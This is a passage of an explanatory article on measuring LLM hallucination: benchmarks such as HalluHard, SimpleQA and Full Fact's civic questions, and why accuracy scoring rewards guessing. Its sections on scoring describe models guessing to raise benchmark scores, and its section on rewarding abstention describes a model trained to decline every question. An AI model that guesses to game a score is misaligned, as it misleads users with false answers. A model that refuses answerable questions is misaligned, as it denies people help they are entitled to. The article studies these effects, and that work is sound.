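General ability could also explain the match with accuracy. Within each family, larger models hallucinated less on HalluHard. For example, the rate fell from 85.1% for GPT-5 nano to 75.9% for GPT-5 mini and 71.8% for the full GPT-5 without thinking. Larger models usually know more, but they are also better at following instructions to cite sources and at reasoning about legal problems.

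How a model uses its knowledge can matter more than a trivia score suggests. On HalluHard's legal questions, GPT-5.2 had a hallucination rate of 46.4% without reasoning and 25.7% with high reasoning. In Ma and Hewitt's tests, telling the same model to think step by step raised its TriviaQA score by less than a point. The two experiments made the model reason in different ways, but its TriviaQA score was also already above 90%, which left little room for improvement. More reasoning does not always help, since Opus 4.5 hallucinated on the legal questions at about the same rate with low and high reasoning effort.

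### Full Fact's daily questions

HalluHard uses simulated users and specialised questions. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has a new benchmark of questions that ordinary citizens might ask, and published its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, in October 2026. For ten weeks, fact-checkers and data scientists put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day (five models, according to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*). The questions ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. People marked the replies for factual accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, how up to date they were, consistency, and balance on democratic questions.

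Full Fact found that the chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the main pieces of misinformation about the more sensitive topics. But some presented an old policy or figure as current, and several gave one nation's rule as if it applied across the UK when England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different rules. The chatbots also used sources unevenly and, in a handful of cases, were clearly inconsistent, including one that abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

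SimpleQA's question rules are designed to exclude these difficulties, so a model with a perfect score could still state last year's benefit rate or give a Scottish user the English rule.

Asking the questions daily was a good way to find inconsistency. But there were only 22 questions, so the results are better evidence of the kinds of errors chatbots make than of how often they make them.

### What a closed-book score could predict

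A closed-book score could in principle predict a model's false statements about stable facts that it has to supply from memory and would also get wrong if asked directly. One example is invented details about little-known research papers. The score should be most informative when search is off, the conversation covers the same sort of facts as the test, and the model rarely declines to answer in either setting.

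Anyone with access to real conversations can estimate how many of the errors are of this kind by taking a sample of false statements, turning each into a short question, and asking the model each question several times without search or the earlier conversation. If an assistant that accepted the £25,000 ISA allowance answers "£20,000" every time, the model had learned the correct figure but didn't use it in the conversation. If it gives the wrong figure every time, missing or outdated knowledge is the more likely cause.

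Suppose 40 of 100 false statements come from missing knowledge. A new model that halves those gaps, and changes in no other way, would make about 20 fewer errors, no matter how much its quiz accuracy improves. The other 60 errors come from causes such as accepting false premises, misreading sources and omitting conditions. Predicting them requires a test in which the model must correct a premise or read a source.

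## Using the score to decide whether a change has reduced hallucination

Developers often use a benchmark to compare a model before and after a change, such as retraining it, rewriting its instructions or adding a check on its answers. Even if the score ranks different models well, it may not reliably show whether such a change has reduced hallucination.

### Why a good ranking can mislead about a change

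Models of different sizes differ greatly in how many facts they have learned, and accuracy reflects that difference, but two versions of one model have usually learned nearly the same facts. The versions are more likely to differ in how readily they answer, how much they write and how they word it. These differences can change accuracy without changing hallucination, or lower both. Training a model to reply "1813" instead of a full sentence raises its exact-match score even if it makes just as many false statements. Training it to decline doubtful questions can lower both its accuracy and its error rate.

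Medical researchers have the same problem with surrogate endpoints, which are measurements that stand in for an outcome such as death. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with more of these beats were more likely to die. The drugs suppressed the beats, but a large trial found that patients who took either of two of these drugs died more often than patients who took a placebo. Similarly, accuracy may help to predict which of two models hallucinates less, but a change that raises accuracy does not necessarily reduce hallucination.

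### Why guessing raises accuracy

Suppose a model's best answer to a question has probability *p* of being right. Accuracy gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so answering earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns zero. Answering is therefore better whenever *p* is above zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that this holds whatever the model believes about the answer, as long as some possible answer would count as correct.

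If a model that knows none of 1,000 people's birthdays guessed instead of declining to answer, it would get about 3 right and 997 wrong. Its accuracy on those questions would rise from 0% to 0.3%, and its error rate from 0% to 99.7%. Accuracy scoring would still reward guessing if the model knew more, because some real questions are unanswerable, as OpenAI points out.

Kalai and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini on the SimpleQA questions as written, then again with an instruction to make its best guess.

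| GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions as written | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Told to guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

The instruction raised accuracy by 5.8 percentage points and the error rate by 55.9, although the model's stored knowledge was the same. Only about 9% of the additional answers were right, so the model had mostly been declining questions it could not answer. The instruction made little difference to o4-mini, which already answered nearly everything. Its accuracy went from 20.6% to 20.2%, so it was ahead of GPT-5-mini on the questions as written and behind when both had to guess. (GPT-5-mini declined more questions here than in the results OpenAI published in 2025, perhaps because the settings differed.)

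Most popular benchmarks reward guessing in this way. Kalai and colleagues examined ten evaluations from four leading leaderboards and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for admitting ignorance. WildBench grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale, but "I don't know" may get only 3 or 4 points because it is unhelpful, while a fair answer that contains hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

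A developer who always keeps the version with the higher accuracy will therefore tend to keep the one that guesses more. The proof shows only what the score rewards. Developers may still choose otherwise, and GPT-5-mini's high abstention rate suggests that OpenAI was willing to give up some accuracy. But a team that does so has to justify a lower score on most leaderboards.

### A filter that cut errors and accuracy together

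Kalai and colleagues tested whether accuracy would favour a simple method of reducing hallucination. In February 2026 they put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four leading models, without mentioning how they would score the answers. Each model answered every question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers agreed. The system returned the first answer if they agreed and abstained otherwise. The method relies on a model giving the same answer when it knows a fact and different answers when it is guessing.

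The table shows the results with and without this filter. Kalai and colleagues report accuracy and a net score (right answers minus wrong ones), and the other columns can be calculated from these to within about a point.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered | Precision when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% | 72% → 87% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% | 53% → 75% |
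| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% | 51% → 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% | 55% → 63% |

The filter cut wrong answers by about two thirds for three of the models and by a third for Claude Opus 4.5, which already declined many questions. Accuracy fell for all four, so someone who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the filter. Per 100 questions, GPT-5 gave 7 fewer right answers and 30 fewer wrong ones.

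The filter could not have raised accuracy even if it had worked perfectly, because it can only keep or withhold the model's first answer. Withholding a correct answer lowers accuracy, and withholding a wrong one leaves it unchanged.

The filter misses false answers that the model gives twice, which helps explain why 9% to 20% of questions still received wrong answers. It also needs three model calls per question instead of one. Kalai and colleagues chose it for its simplicity and note that more effective methods exist.

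### Stating the penalty in the question

One remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers, as the Omniscience Index does. If a wrong answer costs *L* points, answering earns *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) on average, which is more than zero only if

*p* > *L* / (1 + *L*).

Penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer give confidence thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. With a penalty of 3, for example, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

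Some school exams have long used penalties for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, which they call an "open rubric". The seriousness of an error depends on the situation. For example, a wrong capacity limit for a lift matters more than a wrong expansion of an acronym. When the question states the penalty, a model can adjust how often it abstains.

They repeated the experiment with the scoring rule added to each question. The wording offered credit for abstaining instead of a penalty for errors, but the two are equivalent. Giving 1 point for a right answer, 0.75 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer leads to the same decisions as giving 1, 0 and −3. These are the average scores per 100 questions:

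| Model | Penalty of 1, not stated, no filter | Penalty of 1, stated, no filter | Penalty of 1, stated, filter | No penalty, stated, one answer | No penalty, stated, better of two answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 46 | 55 | 71 | 73 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 18 | 30 | 50 | 51 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 22 | 26 | 49 | 51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 14 | 17 | 46 | 47 |

Stating a penalty of 1 improved every model's score even without the filter. For Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, it helped about as much as adding the filter to the original questions did (scores of 21 and 14). Using both improved scores further.

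The filter also improved all four models' scores at penalties of 3 and 9, but without it every model scored below zero, worse than a program that always abstains. A negative score means that the percentage of the model's answers that were right was below the threshold. At a penalty of 9, models were in effect told to answer only when more than 90% sure, but each was right less than 90% of the time when it answered. Models nearly always abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough to avoid negative scores.

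### Objections to stated penalties

Kalai and colleagues conclude that, once the scoring rule is stated, their method helps at every penalty, including zero. At zero, however, the system picked the better of the model's two answers instead of filtering them, because abstaining has no benefit when errors aren't penalized. The gains of one or two points there show that a second attempt can improve a guess, but not that a filter can reduce hallucination without lowering accuracy.

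High penalties also magnify the effect of mistakes in the benchmark. With a penalty of 9, a true answer that contradicts a faulty reference answer scores −9 instead of 1. If 3% of the questions are faulty, as Wei and colleagues estimated for SimpleQA, this could lower a model's score by up to 30 points per 100 questions, while a program that always abstains would lose nothing. Some of the negative scores at this penalty may therefore reflect faulty questions as well as overconfidence.

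Choosing the penalty is also difficult because no single value suits every use. Kalai and colleagues argue that a test should use several penalties, which would also measure how well a model adjusts to each one. They concede that sorting replies into correct, wrong and unanswered is too crude for a reply such as "I would guess 1912".

The most serious objection is that people seldom state a penalty for wrong answers when they talk to a chatbot. A model could learn to abstain when it sees a scoring rule and guess the rest of the time. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that questions without a stated rule are closer to real use. They compare a model to a student who guesses in exams and is more careful elsewhere, but their experiment did not test whether a model that is careful under a stated rule is also careful without one.

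A model trained to decline questions when instructed may not decline them without the instruction. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues trained a small model to decline unanswerable questions, and included an explicit instruction to say "I don't know" in half of the training prompts. When they removed the instruction from the test prompts, the share of unanswerable questions that the model handled correctly fell to zero. They recommend that developers put the instruction in the system prompt, the standing text that a chat model receives before the user's first message. This is practical, but a low error rate measured with the instruction is little evidence of how a product will perform without it.

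### Taking names and dates from the base model

The filter experiment used only short answers. Other researchers have changed a model and then evaluated both its short and long answers, which is a better test of whether accuracy can be used to measure hallucination more broadly.

An early example, *Collaborative decoding of critical tokens for boosting factuality of large language models* (Jin, Peng and colleagues, 2024), starts from the observation that chat training can make a model worse at recalling facts. The base version of Llama 2 70B answered 91.4% of TriviaQA questions correctly when it always chose the most probable next token, compared with 83.3% for the chat version.

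In Jin and colleagues' method, the chat model writes the reply while a separate model checks whether each token belongs to a name, number, date or other detail that has to be exact. If it does, the base model supplies that token instead. Compared with ordinary random sampling from the chat model, the method raised the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 82.5% to 88.0% on TriviaQA and from 46.4% to 51.9% on Natural Questions. Jin and colleagues also used FActScore on biographies of 500 people, and they concluded from their experiments that the method significantly reduces hallucination.

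The gain on the question sets probably reflects fewer false statements, since the method corrects the details that make an answer true or false. But Jin and colleagues marked answers by containment, which does not separate wrong answers from refusals. Their results also include a rival method, inference-time intervention, which uses examples from TruthfulQA to adjust a model's internal activity and make it more truthful. It lowered the TriviaQA score of Llama 2 7B Chat from 69.7% to 48.8%, a drop that could have come from many more false answers or many more refusals.

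### Training a model to give fewer wrong answers

Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good replies so that it produces more of them. For a short question, a correct answer earned 1 point, a refusal 0.1 and a wrong answer nothing. A long answer earned a point only if every claim in it was supported, and it lost points for poor formatting and for giving little information. The training questions included those in TriviaQA's training set and open-ended versions of some of them.

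They tested two small models, Xiaomi's MiMo-7B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, before and after training. These results are for the version of the method that also checks a summary of the model's reasoning:

| Measure | MiMo-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, correct | 36.5% → 45.9% | 33.7% → 45.4% |
| TriviaQA, wrong | 61.5% → 27.9% | 65.9% → 28.9% |
| SimpleQA, correct | 1.9% → 2.2% | 2.7% → 1.8% |
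| SimpleQA, wrong | 51.1% → 14.2% | 70.6% → 13.0% |
| FActScore, precision | 19.1% → 27.2% | 28.7% → 75.7% |
| FActScore, claims per answer | 19.7 → 11.3 | 16.6 → 8.0 |
| LongFact, precision | 84.7% → 91.2% | 89.9% → 97.3% |
| LongFact, claims per answer | 23.3 → 15.9 | 22.6 → 14.7 |

The error rate on short questions and the precision of long answers both improved for both models on all four tests. Accuracy did not improve consistently. On SimpleQA, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell slightly while its wrong answers fell by more than four fifths. Accuracy rose on TriviaQA, but the models had trained on questions from that benchmark, with a reward for matching the reference answer exactly. Familiar questions and a better answer format could explain part of the gain.

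The long answers improved partly by becoming shorter, which removed true claims as well as false ones. On LongFact, the average Qwen3-4B answer went from about 20 true claims and 2.3 false ones to 14 true and 0.4 false. The share of Qwen3-4B's FActScore biographies without a false claim rose from 5% to 44%, but this counts refusals as error-free, and the trained model refused about 30% of the requests. Only about 14% of the requests would then have produced a biography without errors.

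The result also depends on when the model is tested during training. MiMo-7B's error rate on TriviaQA fell steeply in the first 40 of 140 training steps, while its accuracy barely changed. Accuracy rose substantially only after the error rate had levelled off. A developer who looked only at accuracy at step 40 would have missed most of the drop in errors.

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, separated knowledge from willingness to answer by testing each model with and without the option to say "I don't know". They trained Qwen3-8B on real users' requests, rewarding it only when nothing in its reply contradicted documents retrieved from the web. They then asked it questions from PopQA and from GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. When the model could say "I don't know", its average error rate fell from 60.6% to 27.6%. When it had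 to answer, its accuracy barely changed, from 20.2% to 20.6% on PopQA and from 48.2% to 48.8% on GPQA. The model had learned to decline questions it would have got wrong, without learning or forgetting many facts.

Its long answers improved as well. The average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 to 8.6). This is a better result than the one on LongFact, because the model removed false claims and kept nearly all the true ones.

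Chen and colleagues also found that when they rewarded Qwen3-8B for overall quality, as rated by a language model, its error rate on short questions fell from 60.6% to 58.4%, but the share of false claims in its long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. Its forced-answer accuracy on GPQA rose by four points. The 4-billion-parameter version also improved on short answers and got worse on long ones. These shifts are small, but a plausible cause is that the ratings favored detail over accuracy.

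### When a model learns to decline too much

A low error rate can also result from abstaining too often. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models on medical questions with four options plus "I don't know". A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 point, and the reward for abstaining varied. If that reward is *r*, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above (1 + *r*)/2.

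| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Granite 2B: correct / wrong / unanswered | Qwen3-4B: correct / wrong / unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

The results fit the incentive argument closely. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so abstaining never scores better than guessing at a reward of −0.5, and neither model abstained. At 0.3, Granite abstained on every question, which is obvious from its accuracy but not from its error rate. The test had only about 100 questions, so small differences mean little, but the overall pattern is clear. Accuracy is still worth reporting after a change, to check whether the lower error rate came with fewer correct answers.

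### Teaching a model new facts

According to OpenAI, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) showed that fine-tuning (further training) on new information can lower a model's hallucination rate at first and raise it later, although added knowledge might be expected to raise accuracy and lower the error rate together. Two developers who use the same data but stop training at different points could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the new information reduces hallucination.

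A developer who trains a model on new facts should test it at several stages of training, both on questions about those facts and on a separate set of questions it answered correctly before the training. Otherwise, the developer could see the score on the new facts rise and miss new errors on the old ones.

### A before-and-after report for one change

Suppose a developer trains a chat model to be more careful. The developer asks both versions the same 1,000 short questions, in the words users would use and with no instruction about abstaining, then repeats them with an instruction to always answer. Both versions also answer 200 requests that call for long replies, once at whatever length they choose and once at a fixed length of 300 words. These are invented results:

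| Figure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Short questions: correct | 52% | 50% |
| Short questions: wrong | 40% | 22% |
| Short questions: unanswered | 8% | 28% |
| Short questions: precision when answering | 57% | 69% |
| Short questions, told to always answer: correct | 54% | 54% |
| Long requests declined | 2% | 6% |
| True claims per long answer | 25.5 | 21.6 |
| False claims per long answer | 4.5 | 2.4 |
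| Precision of long answers | 85% | 90% |
| Precision of long answers at 300 words | 85% | 86% |

Accuracy alone suggests that the change made the model slightly worse. The next two rows show that the changed model gives 18 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and declines 20 more. Its accuracy is the same when it has to answer, so it has not gained or lost much knowledge but has become better at declining questions it would get wrong.

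The long answers contain nearly half as many false claims, but also about four fewer true ones. At a fixed length, precision is almost unchanged, so most of the improvement comes from leaving out doubtful details. Leaving them out may suit a medical assistant better than a brainstorming tool.

The developer also has to rule out chance and marking errors. Because both versions answered the same questions, the developer can count how many answers changed. If 60 went from correct to not correct and 40 went the other way, the net loss is 20, and chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 10 (the square root of the 100 changed answers). The two-point fall in accuracy is therefore borderline, while the drop of 180 in wrong answers is far too large to be chance. To catch marking errors, people should check a sample of the judge's marks for each version.

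With these figures, the developer can say that the new version makes fewer false statements on these tests, mainly because it declines more questions and includes less detail. To say the same about ordinary chat, the developer would need to count both versions' errors on a new sample of conversations that weren't chosen because the old version made mistakes in them.
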